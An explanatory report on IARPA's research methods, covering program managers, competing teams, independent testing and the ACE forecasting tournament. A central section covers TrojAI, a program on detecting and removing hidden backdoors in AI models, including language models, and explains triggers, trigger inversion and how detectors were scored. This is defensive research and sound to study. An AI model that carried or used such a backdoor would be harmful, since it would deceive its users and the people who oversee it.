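# How IARPA runs research: program managers, competing teams, independent tests and prize challenges

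## The agency, its program managers and how a program begins

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds long-range research for the US intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). It is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates those agencies, and it takes its name and much of its method from the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). IARPA hires scientists and engineers for a few years at a time as program managers to run its programs. Each program is a research effort with measurable goals and a fixed length, usually three to five years. IARPA has no laboratory of its own, and outside teams, which it calls performers, do the research.

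By July 2017 IARPA had funded more than 500 organizations in over a dozen countries, according to Bonvillian's book chapter *IARPA*, which draws largely on information from Jason Matheny, the agency's director at the time. About a third of the money went to universities and colleges, another third to small firms, and the rest to large firms and government-backed laboratories. Most of the work is unclassified, and performers may publish it. IARPA hands the results to the intelligence agencies, which decide what to do with them, and does not field technology itself.

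### Origins, offices and directors

IARPA gave its founding date as 2006 on its website in 2020, but gives it as 2007 on its current history page, *Our Mission*. The earlier date fits the proposal for the agency, and the later one its creation. Defense One's *The future of intelligence* (2008) recounts that John Negroponte, then Director of National Intelligence, was already promoting the new unit in public in September 2006. He complained that the agencies put most of their money into big programs that brought small improvements. ODNI formally told Congress of its plan only in January 2007.

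In a May 2007 report to the U.S. Congress, the House intelligence committee objected to ODNI's plan for IARPA, though it agreed that near-term problems were drawing resources away from long-term research. ODNI wanted IARPA to take over basic research that individual agencies were managing, but it had not explained how the new body would work, what would happen to the existing research units or how its director would be chosen. The committee's bill removed the research centers from IARPA and withheld part of the money for new projects until ODNI supplied details. That July, ODNI's *100 Day Plan Integration and Collaboration Follow-Up Report* listed no progress beyond writing and circulating an implementation plan. ODNI then narrowed IARPA's scope, reduced its funding and received approval to proceed in October 2007.

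ODNI built most of IARPA from existing units. *Igniting a Technical Renaissance*, an AFCEA article from that October, lists the three units that ODNI merged: the National Technology Alliance, which belonged to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Intelligence Technology Innovation Center at the CIA, and the NSA's Disruptive Technology Office. The Disruptive Technology Office had begun in 1998 as the Advanced Research and Development Activity, which was modeled on DARPA, and it became part of IARPA in December 2007. Steven Nixon, ODNI's head of science and technology, told AFCEA that the units had to leave their parent agencies because an agency that must choose between a current operation and long-term research will choose the operation: "You're always shooting at the closest wolf to the sled." The Director of National Intelligence named Lisa Porter, a physicist who had worked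 at DARPA, as IARPA's first director in January 2008 (ODNI, *DNI Names First Director of IARPA*, 2008). IARPA had a staff of about 80 at that point and issued a call for research proposals in February.

Today the agency has two research offices. The Office of Analysis looks for ways to get more insight from data that is huge, scattered, changing and often unreliable. The Office of Collection tries to make the data that intelligence agencies gather more valuable. Older documents use other names because directors have repeatedly reorganized the offices. In 2013 IARPA's *Organization* listed three, for Incisive Analysis, Smart Collection, and Safe and Secure Operations. IARPA later added a fourth for forecasting, the Office for Anticipating Surprise, which some sources call the office for anticipatory intelligence. Matheny, who became director in 2015, abolished the offices so that program managers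 reported directly to him. Catherine Marsh, who took over in 2019, created the present two. In IARPA's *High-Risk/High-Payoff Part 1*, an episode of the agency's podcast, Rob Rahmer, the first head of the Office of Analysis, defends the extra layer of management on the grounds that decisions had piled up waiting for the director without it.

IARPA's current director is Russell Miller, whose appointment IARPA's *Leadership* dates to December 2025. IARPA (2026) quotes Miller as director in an April announcement of five programs under new contracting rules. IARPA's *Our People* still lists Rick Muller, appointed in April 2024, as the sixth director, but the quantum computing company IonQ had announced Muller as a vice president by July 2025, according to Intelligence Community News' *Rick Muller*. Jack Cooper, a former program manager, has been Miller's deputy since August 2026. Both research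 offices have acting heads.

### From an idea to a solicitation

IARPA said in 2013 that it would start a program only if it had both a good idea and an exceptional manager to lead it. On its recruiting page, it invites people with an idea that could help the intelligence agencies to apply for the manager's job. Rahmer, a computer scientist with a background in cyber operations, took a less direct route, arriving around the start of 2012 as a contractor who assessed progress on someone else's program. At the time, defenders mostly responded to cyberattacks after they had happened, and Rahmer thought that software might forecast them. With coaching from Matheny, then a program manager, Rahmer developed this idea into a proposal for a program called CAUSE.

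Every such proposal has to answer the Heilmeier questions, named after George Heilmeier, a former director of DARPA. Their wording varies, but in the version Rahmer gave on IARPA's podcast there are five, and a poor answer to any of them is a reason for the agency to turn an idea down.

1. *What are you trying to do?* The candidate states the goal briefly and ties it to an intelligence problem. If the problem is really a military one, the idea may belong at DARPA.
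2. *Who does this today, and what are the limits of their approach?* The answer covers published research and existing tools, including classified ones. It exposes proposals that repeat work which DARPA or another agency has finished or has under way.
3. *What is new in your approach, and why is now the right time?* The candidate points to recent results on which the program can build and sets out what performers must overcome in each phase, or stage. Ideas with no such foundation fail here, however attractive the goal.
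4. *Who cares, and what are the risks?* This answer is often classified, because it describes how agencies would use the result. It weeds out research that nobody in the agencies has asked for or would adopt.
5. *How long will it take, what will it cost, and how will you measure success?* A candidate who cannot propose a measurement that an independent group could carry out does not have a program yet.

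The second question takes the most reading. Rahmer would pull some of the cited papers, especially in unfamiliar fields such as biology, to check that they supported the candidate's claims. A colleague had also given Rahmer a rule of thumb that some experts will call a promising idea impossible and others will insist that they already do it. The truth is usually somewhere in between. Sometimes DARPA turns out to have done the work a few years ago, and development stops.

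IARPA's *High-Risk/High-Payoff Part 2* describes two further filters. Several directors wanted problems that many agencies share, since each agency has a research organization for its own needs. Rahmer also says bluntly that a candidate who already holds a patent and knows how to build the invention should find an investor. The process also changes ideas that pass these filters. The manager Tim McKinnon first wanted a program on hiding the authorship of a text, to protect privacy. Rahmer pressed him to work on the reverse problem as well, identifying who or what had written a text, because language models had made it urgent. The resulting program, HIATUS, covered both.

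If the evidence is too thin to justify a full program, IARPA may first fund a "seedling", a small study that tests the central idea. The candidate then makes a "new start" pitch to the director. Under Marsh, the idea needed early support from people at the agencies that might use the result, and she wanted many of them in the room. Rahmer remembers the preparation as a long series of people explaining why the program would not work. If the pitch succeeds, the director gives the candidate a budget and permission to publish a Broad Agency Announcement (BAA), the public document that sets out the program's goals, tests and rules and invites proposals.

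A BAA specifies much about a program before any team signs a contract. A typical example is IARPA's *Scientific Advances to Continuous Insider Threat Evaluation (SCITE) Program* (2015), which concerns insider threats, people who abuse their access to an organization to spy, sabotage or do violence. IARPA published it on June 18, 2015, with first proposals due on August 10. The research was to run from that December to December 2018 in three one-year phases, of which the first was firm and the other two were options. The document names Paul Lehner as the program manager and splits the research into two thrusts, for which teams could bid separately.

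One thrust was about "active indicators". Most monitoring software waits for suspicious behavior. An active indicator provokes it, for example by planting a hint that somebody may notice certain kinds of file search. An employee with honest reasons to search will probably ignore the hint, while a spy may stop. Each team had to deliver at least two tested indicators every six months, and these were the targets:

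| Month | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spies who react (more than) | 20% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Share of ordinary users who react, as a fraction of the spies' share (less than) | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/20 | 1/20 |
| Share of reactions that the software detects (more than) | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 80% |

The second row sets the most demanding target. By the end, a reaction had to be more than twenty times as common among spies as among everybody else. Even an indicator that met this target would not be usable as an alarm by itself. In an organization of 10,000 people with ten spies, an indicator that only just met the final target would draw a reaction from about five of the spies and up to 250 innocent colleagues. It could narrow a search, and a second or third indicator could narrow it further.

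In the other thrust, teams had to predict how well a whole detection system would perform, given a description of its parts. IARPA wanted the predictions to be accurate and their stated uncertainty to be reliable, so 60% of the ranges that a team gave with 60% confidence should contain the true value. Under the announcement, teams could not use the money to develop new passive monitoring tools, to develop new algorithms for combining warning signs, or to commercialize anything. They could study the psychology of spies only where it led to active indicators. Teams chose their own programming languages and designed their own experiments. IARPA suggested one possible experiment, a game in which some players try to steal files without getting caught.

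### What a manager controls, and for how long

The person who wrote the BAA then runs the program. According to IARPA's *Our Program Managers*, the manager is responsible for the goals, the test criteria, the milestones and all technical, procurement and financial matters. According to Bonvillian, the manager leads the review of proposals and, once work begins, talks to each team every two weeks, reads a written report from each team every month and meets each team in person every quarter. Senior staff and outside reviewers review the program every six months, but between reviews the manager has wide freedom within the approved budget.

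A program manager's responsibilities include recommending that a program end early. CAUSE depended on an outside organization for records of real attacks, which IARPA needed to score the forecasts. The organization stopped sharing them, the backup sources had already fallen through, and some results were below target anyway. Rahmer, the program manager, advised the director to end the program, and IARPA did. Years later, Rahmer regretted not having required the competing teams to bring data that they could share with one another. Some later IARPA programs have made this a condition of the proposal.

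All managers serve limited terms, about as long as a typical program. IARPA argues that new people bring new ideas, and a manager who will stay only a few years has little reason to protect an old program. IARPA had about 25 managers in July 2017. More than 100 people have held the job since IARPA began, according to a figure it published while Muller was director and still had on its website in 2026. Based on these two numbers, the average stay appears to be roughly four years or a little less.

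Rotating program managers creates problems for IARPA that affect DARPA less. An IARPA manager needs a high-level security clearance before starting work, which takes several months and sometimes more than a year, so the agency cannot quickly replace someone who leaves. It also loses what that person knew about the field and the teams. Bonvillian lists three remedies. Managers often recruit their own successors. Support contractors, who stay on when managers leave, remember what happened and why. And IARPA sometimes plans programs in sequence, as in quantum computing, where a series of technical milestones can pass from one manager to the next.

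These measures are sensible, but Bonvillian learned of them from the agency's director and offers no evidence of how well they work. IARPA's move in the summer of 2019 raises doubts about them. The agency went from College Park, Maryland, to Bethesda, nine or ten miles around the Washington beltway, and the longer commute led both managers and contractors to leave, though each group was supposed to cover for the other. The remaining managers took over the programs of those who had left, and then the pandemic made hiring even harder. The agency's public list from 2020 names only fifteen managers, although it may leave out people who run classified work. When Marsh set up the new offices, her first instruction to Rahmer was to start several programs that year and the next, which meant finding people to run them.

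### IARPA and DARPA

DARPA can absorb such losses more easily. It had about 100 managers when IARPA had 25, and its budget was about $3 billion in 2008, when IARPA's was secret but certainly smaller. In other respects the two agencies are similar. Neither has its own laboratories, although Defense One mistakenly described this as a difference between them.

DARPA and IARPA differ more in their customers. DARPA works for the armed forces and has often relied on private companies to turn its research into products, as it did with computing. Nixon expected the same of IARPA in 2007, and told AFCEA that intelligence problems such as searching enormous data sets would interest industry more than stealth bombers did. Ten years later, Bonvillian found few commercial outlets for IARPA's research. The agency was funding quantum and superconducting computers that had no apparent market, and translation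 from languages that few companies cared about. Such results may well go unused unless the intelligence agencies adopt them.

The sources seem to disagree about whether IARPA uses peer review, in which independent scientists judge each other's work. Bonvillian writes that both agencies rely on strong managers and do without peer review systems, while IARPA called peer review a critical element of carrying out its programs. Both are probably right, but about different stages of a program. The manager leads the choice of winning proposals, with advice from the agencies that may use the result, whereas a typical science foundation would have a panel of independent scientists choose. Outside experts take part later, at the six-monthly reviews and when performers submit their papers to journals.

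## Competing teams and independent tests

IARPA usually pays several teams to pursue the same goal. A separate group tests what they produce and scores every team on the same metrics. Bonvillian reports that many programs ran as tournaments of this kind under Matheny. Every six months, IARPA held reviews with the agencies that might use the results to decide whether to keep funding each team and the program as a whole. It typically cut at least one team per phase.

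When several teams work on a problem, the manager does not have to guess at the start which approach will succeed. But IARPA also pays for the approaches that fail, so it needs a reliable way to tell which ones work. The manager gets updates through calls every two weeks, monthly reports and quarterly meetings, but these mostly cover what the teams think of their own work. Test and evaluation (T&E) gives the reviewers a second opinion. According to Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review*, Matheny put T&E at a fourth of the agency's budget and had recently hired a chief of testing to make sure that the tests followed good practice in experimental design and statistics.

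IARPA's conflict-of-interest rules separate testers from performers, mostly by type of organization. Government agencies, federally funded research centers and university-affiliated laboratories with close government ties may not compete for IARPA's research contracts. The centers and laboratories often see sensitive plans and other companies' secrets, which would give them an unfair advantage. IARPA can still pay these organizations directly for work that private firms cannot supply, and it tends to choose its testers from them. Support contractors, who attend internal meetings and program reviews, may not be performers on any IARPA program while they hold that role. A company whose employee advises on a program as a technical consultant may not compete in that program and might also be barred from its successors. IARPA can make exceptions, but it promises not to make them routinely.

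### TrojAI's teams and testers

TrojAI, an example of this kind of testing, was a program on hidden backdoors in AI models. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, then gives the answer an attacker wants. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the sign has a yellow sticky note on it. Ordinary tests will probably miss the backdoor because the trigger is rare, and the buyer of a finished model often cannot check how it was made. IARPA therefore wanted software that could inspect the model itself and estimate the probability that it contained a backdoor.

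IARPA announced the program in May 2019, with Jeff Alstott as program manager and a planned length of two years. Work began in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended the program and added the goal of removing backdoors as well as finding them. The last performers finished in December 2024, by which time Kristopher Reese had replaced Alstott in the usual rotation of managers. The main account of the results is the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026). The manager, testers and performers helped write it, so its general verdict that the program succeeded is not independent, though its unflattering results are easier to trust.

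IARPA's *TrojAI* lists four testers, all of a type that may not compete for IARPA's contracts: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. There were also four lead performers, most of them with university partners:

- Arm, the chip designer, with the University of California San Diego and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County
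- the International Computer Science Institute
- Peraton, a government contractor, with Purdue, Indiana University and the University of Massachusetts
- SRI International, a research institute, with Boston University and Stony Brook

Unlike teams in the usual tournament, TrojAI's teams were "not competing against each other", according to the 2019 announcement. IARPA planned to choose teams with complementary skills, expected them all to stay for the full two years, and wanted them to hold weekly joint meetings and publish their code. But NIST posted every team's scores on a public leaderboard, which outsiders could also enter, and the final report repeatedly calls the program a competition.

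### Sequestered tests

The testers organized the work into more than two dozen rounds, starting with models that classify images and moving on to text, object detection, game playing, cybersecurity and finally large language models. They trained 19,264 models for these rounds, about half of them with backdoors. Most rounds had three sets of models. Performers received the training set, with labels showing which models had backdoors, and used it to develop their detectors. The test set, which decided the official results, was sequestered, meaning that performers never saw it. The testers also kept back a holdout set as a check on the test itself. These four rounds give an idea of the numbers:

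| Round | Training | Test | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Sentiment of text, April 2021 | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | none |
| Removal from language models, October 2024 | 2 | 21 | none |

These numbers help to explain why T&E is so expensive. A fairly simple image model took five to ten hours to train on a fast graphics processor. At that rate, a single processor would need about one to two years to train the 1,583 models of the February 2021 round. The testers also made some 28,000 models that went unused because they fell short of the criteria or were surplus. TrojAI had the least test data for large language models, the kind that now matters most, because they cost so much more to produce. The rounds included only 194 of them, about 1% of the total.

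To enter a round, a team uploaded one file containing its detector and all the software the detector needed. NIST's server fetched the file, ran it on the test models in a virtual machine with no network connection, and posted the score. The 2019 announcement allowed 24 hours for the whole test set, or about 15 minutes per model in the first round, which helped rule out brute-force searches for triggers.

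IARPA did not send the test models to the teams because it wanted a detector that would work without an expert, and researchers who had the models could have examined them by hand. Sending the models would have been easier. Research software often needs its author nearby to keep it running, and some teams struggled to make theirs stable enough to run unattended.

Sequestered data can still leak through the scores. TrojAI's teams could submit about twice a day, so a team could keep whatever changes raised its score and gradually fit its software to models it had never seen. NIST used the holdout set to check for this. In the February 2021 round, detectors often did better on the training models than on the other two sets, so some teams had fitted their software too closely to the public examples. The detectors did not do noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, which suggests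 that no team had exploited the repeated submissions.

In the same round, a group from Purdue and Rutgers, working with Perspecta (later part of Peraton), made three submissions that did very well on the training models and badly on the sequestered ones. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on the sequestered ones, well enough to beat the target. Without the sequestered models, the earlier submissions would have looked better.

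### How the metric steered the teams

Each detector had to output a probability *p* that a model contained a backdoor. IARPA scored these probabilities with cross entropy, which equals −ln(*p*) if the model has a backdoor and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is clean. A lower average is better. A detector that outputs 0.5 every time averages 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half of that, 0.345.

Cross entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a model is clean, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.30, an output of 0.99 gives 4.61, and an output of 1 gives an infinite loss. But a buyer who rejects every model that scores above 0.5 would wrongly reject the clean model in all three cases.

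Suppose a detector examines ten models, answers with 99% confidence each time, and gets nine right. Its average cross entropy is 0.47, so it misses the target. If its designers cap its confidence at 90%, the average falls to 0.33 and the detector beats the target, although it still gets the same nine models right.

Teams soon noticed this. According to Reese and colleagues, early detectors were often right about which models had backdoors, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often the detector was right. The teams spent significant time on calibration and learned to clip extreme probabilities, as in the example. The leaderboard also showed other measures, including the Brier score, which penalizes confident errors less and which IARPA also used in its forecasting tournament. According to NIST's *Results*, though, the main table listed only one submission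 per team, the one with the lowest cross entropy.

The program eventually made ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, its main measure for detection. The curve plots the share of backdoored models that a detector catches against the share of clean models that it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. Clipping and calibration no longer help, because only the order of the scores matters.

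This solved one problem but created another. A detector that scores every clean model 0.51 and every backdoored model 0.52 has a perfect ROC-AUC, but a buyer with a single model to check wouldn't know which scores indicate a backdoor. Cross entropy had penalized a real fault, since a detector that is wrong with 99% confidence is more dangerous than one that is wrong and unsure. Reese and colleagues describe a focus on both measures in the lessons at the end of their report, which seems better than relying on either alone.

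Removing a backdoor needed a different metric, because a method can easily get rid of a backdoor by ruining the model. The testers called theirs fidelity:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

Attack success is the share of cases in which the trigger works. If a method cuts it from 0.9 to 0.3 while the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs falls from 0.80 to 0.76, the first factor is 0.67, the second is 0.95, and fidelity, their product, is 0.63. A method that removed the backdoor completely but lowered accuracy to 0.51 would get almost the same score, though many users would want the first model and have no use for the second.

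For clean models, the testers set the first factor to 1, so the score depended only on how much ability the model kept. This is reasonable, but it makes the results for language models look better than they were. The averages on the leaderboard imply that nine of the 21 test models were clean, so a method that did nothing would have scored about 0.43. The best entry in late December 2024 scored 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time after treatment. Another entry scored 0.30, less than doing nothing would have. It cut attack success to 41%, but the models' results on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, fell to 25%, which is what guessing would achieve.

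### What the tests found

Most detectors used either weight analysis or trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, without running the model. It is fast and did best on small models when teams had plenty of known examples for comparison, but it got much worse as models grew. Trigger inversion searches for an input that reliably sets off suspicious behavior. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the rounds, especially with the larger models that came later.

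Detectors did not transfer well between domains. A technique that worked on image models often failed on language models, and the teams had to do significant work to adapt it. Transfer was weak even within image classification, where NIST tested detectors from each of three rounds on the models from the other two. A detector from Arm's partners in San Diego did well on the December 2020 models, for which it was submitted, but poorly on models from the rounds before and after. The Purdue and Rutgers group's detectors handled a wider range of models in each successive round. The testers pushed the other teams to handle a wider range too by releasing fewer training models, sometimes just one clean model and one with a backdoor.

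False alarms were a problem throughout, and some are hard to classify. A clean model can learn a misleading shortcut on its own, such as linking cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker can sometimes exploit that shortcut just like a planted backdoor. A detector that flags such a model loses points because the testers put no backdoor there, even though the warning might be useful to the model's user.

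The testers also found that the best scores depended on which backdoors they had chosen to include. A backdoored language model qualified for the April 2024 round only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams' detectors perfectly separated the backdoored test models from the clean ones, with a ROC-AUC of 1. The testers then tried these detectors on 12 models they had excluded because their triggers were less reliable. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

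Twelve models is a very small sample, and the official test set was no larger. In a similar experiment with question-answering models from 2023, less reliable triggers lowered the typical detector's ROC-AUC by less than 0.05. Still, four perfect scores on the language models did not show that the problem was solved. An attacker who can try a trigger many times, or on many users, does not need it to work 95% of the time.

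Removing triggers remains an unsolved problem for every kind of model. Reese said in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'* that one method, training a smaller model to reproduce the suspect model's behavior, was fairly reliable at removing some triggers. But according to the final report, no method lets a defender be certain that a model is clean.

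TrojAI suggests that managing by score works only if the testers have the time and money to question their own scores. The metric led teams to spend effort on clipping probabilities, and detectors could score well in a round by suiting one set of models. The testers found these problems because they had kept extra models and the teams' software, and could run new experiments with both. If IARPA had paid only for a ranking, it would have seen only that four detectors had perfect scores in the language-model round. A fixed target also did some good, because once a team had beaten a round, it tended to try more experimental methods, even though its scores got worse.

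The experiments also produced some evidence for funding several teams at once. Combinations of detectors from different teams did better than combinations from a single team, presumably because the teams made different mistakes. That benefit depends on the teams taking different approaches, and IARPA would lose some of it by keeping only the leading team.

### BENGAL

The teams in BENGAL, IARPA's program on the flaws of large language models, work on different problems, so a common test would make little sense. Under the draft plan in IARPA's *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), each team proposes its own tests, metrics and targets, and an independent group verifies the results three times in each of two one-year phases. IARPA would not consider a proposal without a test that others could repeat. This arrangement gives the teams more influence over how IARPA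 judges them and makes them harder to compare with one another.

The BENGAL program aims to let intelligence agencies use language models safely. The 2023 draft had four topics, but IARPA's *BENGAL* now lists three: false or unsupported output, the leaking of sensitive information, and unreliable or deliberately corrupted sources. Bias, the first word of the program's full name, is no longer listed. Steven Rieber manages the program, and Los Alamos National Laboratory does the testing. The performers are Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California. Carnegie Mellon can take part even though its Software Engineering Institute tested TrojAI, apparently because the ban covers only the institute.

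BENGAL's start date is unclear. Hansen (2024), in *IARPA Advances BENGAL Program*, reported that IARPA had chosen the performers and that the two-year program had begun that year. IARPA now says the program begins in 2026, which would put it in its first year.

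## Forecasting tournaments and open prize challenges

In a forecasting tournament, the testers do not have to hide the answers, because nobody knows them yet. IARPA's best-known program, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), was a forecasting tournament that ran from 2010 to 2015, with Matheny as its first program manager. Its goal was to find better ways to combine many people's judgments about world events into a single probability.

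The BAA, IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), explains that many events that matter to national security leave too little data for statistical forecasts, so forecasters have to rely on judgment. The plain average of many independent judgments tends to be more accurate than the judgment of a single expert or a committee. Researchers had found this average hard to beat, but studies at the time suggested that giving some forecasters more weight than others might improve on it.

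### The rules of ACE

IARPA funded five university-based teams. Each recruited its own volunteers, who had to agree not to forecast for another team. Under the BAA, the government's testers would recruit a separate control group and use the unweighted average of its forecasts as the baseline. The teams had to beat that baseline by 20% after the first year, 35% after the second, 50% after the third and more than 50% in the fourth. Since the measure was an error score, a 50% improvement meant having half the baseline's error.

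Every year, each team nominated 50 unclassified questions, with a source that would settle each one. The program manager then sent all the teams the same questions, about 100 a year. A typical question was whether a certain country would default on its debt in 2011. From the second year on, the plan included conditional questions, such as how fast the eurozone would grow if that country defaulted.

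IARPA wanted methods that would still work when intelligence analysts used them. It asked for volunteers as varied as the analysts and planned to test the software with real analysts in the final year. Teams could pay volunteers a little for their time but could reward accuracy only with things like certificates and medals. The software also had to present its output in a way that people with little statistical training could understand. By the third year, test users had to score 95% on questions about what the output meant.

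The teams' papers report accuracy as a Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and the result:

Brier score = Σ (probability given to an outcome − result)²

A forecast's score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability given to each possible outcome and the result, which is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. A forecaster who gives an event a 0.8 chance of happening, and so a 0.2 chance of not happening, scores (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28 if it does not. A forecaster who answers 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5 whatever happens.

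Forecasters get the lowest (best) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance can expect an average of 0.32 by reporting 80%, and 0.40 by reporting 100%. The score penalizes overconfidence less heavily than the cross entropy used in TrojAI.

IARPA scored the forecasts for every day that a question was open and averaged the daily scores, which rewarded teams for being right early. Lower scores are better. On a question that lasts 100 days, a team that moves from 50% to a correct 90% after ten days averages about 0.07, while a team that waits until day 50 averages 0.26. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) points out a flaw in this rule. A question about whether a leader will resign by a certain date closes early if the leader resigns, so the average covers fewer days and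 each counts for more. Forecasters can therefore gain by giving such events a slightly higher probability than they believe is right.

### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock at the University of Pennsylvania, won the tournament. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. The team started with 2,246 volunteers and paid each a flat $150 for the first year, regardless of their accuracy. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team ran an experiment within IARPA's contest by randomly assigning volunteers to different ways of working.

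Some volunteers took a 45-minute course in probability. It taught them to look up how often similar events had happened before, to average estimates from several sources and to watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, and others worked in online teams of up to 25, where they could share news and criticize one another's reasoning. After the first year, the project took the best 2%, 60 people whom it called superforecasters, and put them in five teams of twelve. These are the average Brier scores from the second year, by the time at which people made the forecast:

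| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week of a question, untrained people working alone did little better than someone who always answers 50%. The superforecasters did about as well in that week as the untrained people did in the last one. They also kept their lead from one year to the next, which they would not have done if their first-year scores had been luck. The experiment cannot show how much of their success came from talent and how much from good teammates or the flattering title "superforecaster", because they got all of these together. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*,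 a later paper in the same journal, uses the tournament's data to examine how much uncontrolled differences in method affected the results for ordinary teams and training.

The project then combined the forecasts by computer. It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and it "extremized" the result, moving it closer to 0% or 100%. If ten people with different information each put the chance of an event at 70%, together they have more evidence than any one of them, so the group should be more confident than 70%. One way to extremize a probability is to convert it to odds and raise the odds to a power. With a power of 2, odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, and 70% becomes about 84%. The right power depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, so a team has to estimate it from past questions.

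*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the Good Judgment Project's best methods beat the control group's average by 60% and the other teams by 40%. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues estimate that training and teamwork each improved accuracy by about 10%, and that the algorithm improved it by a further 35% over plain averaging. The largest gain thus came from the algorithm, which is arithmetic that any organization could apply to its own staff's forecasts. Other figures vary with the year and the comparison group. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes the project's own account of a 60% lead over the official control group in the first year and 78% in the second. Either lead would have met IARPA's target for the third year.

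Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* recounts that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams after the second year, while the winners continued for two more years. The BAA had warned that teams offering only minor improvements would not continue. The losing teams still made useful discoveries, for which Tetlock and colleagues credit them generously. One group found a way to distinguish the members of a crowd who contribute to its accuracy from the free riders. Another argued for judging forecasts by the area under the curve, the measure that TrojAI later adopted for backdoor detectors.

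### Did the volunteers beat analysts with secrets?

ACE became famous for the claim that ordinary people with an internet connection had beaten professionals with access to classified information. A New Hampshire Public Radio story (2014) put the superforecasters' lead over intelligence officers at a reported 30%. The figure had appeared in a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, which attributed it to a participant in the project.

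Better evidence came from a comparison by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, and colleagues. The intelligence agencies had their own prediction market, in which analysts with clearances traded on the probability of events. Between the fall of 2013 and early summer 2014, these analysts and the Good Judgment volunteers forecast the same 139 questions. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that now develops and promotes the project's approach. They concede that the company's website added to the confusion about what the study compared.

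The study compared the analysts' prediction market with a winning method that pooled, weighted and extremized forecasts from both ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, not with superforecasters alone. Prediction markets work poorly when few people trade, and a classified one can admit only people with clearances. Technicalities and colleagues report that when Goldstein compared the analysts' market with a market of Good Judgment volunteers, the two did about equally well. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. On this evidence, the pooling algorithm explains much of the winning method's lead, and the analysts might have done just as well with it.

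Goldstein's team also chose the winning method after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate its lead. They answer this well by pointing out that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it. A harder problem is that nobody knows who traded on which question. A specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been guessing at the price of the ruble, and if so, the market did not test expert opinion.

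Intelligence agencies usually make forecasts in written reports rather than prediction markets, and they use phrases such as "a fair chance" instead of numbers. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) had five analysts read such reports and estimate the probabilities they implied. By this measure, the market was significantly more accurate than the reports. Mandel (2019) objected in the commentary *Too soon to tell* that the accuracy of the analysts' own forecasts correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with the accuracy of the forecasts they found in the reports, so the study may have measured the analysts' accuracy rather than the reports'.

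The evidence supports the claim that a large group of volunteers without access to classified information, helped by a good algorithm, beat a prediction market of analysts who had access. This is narrower than the famous claim, because it leaves open whether superforecasters are better than analysts and does not show that classified information is useless. The narrower claim may be more useful to IARPA, since an agency can use the algorithm and keep its analysts.

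### Adding machine forecasts

IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, tested whether machine forecasts could improve on a human crowd. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes one entry, SAGE, from the University of Southern California and its partners. The SAGE team included researchers from both the winning and losing sides of ACE. SAGE competed against two other systems in 2019, according to USC Viterbi's *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (2020). MATRICS, another system from the program, also gave people machine guidance before combining their forecasts with the machine's (*Operational Collective Intelligence of Humans and Machines*, 2024).

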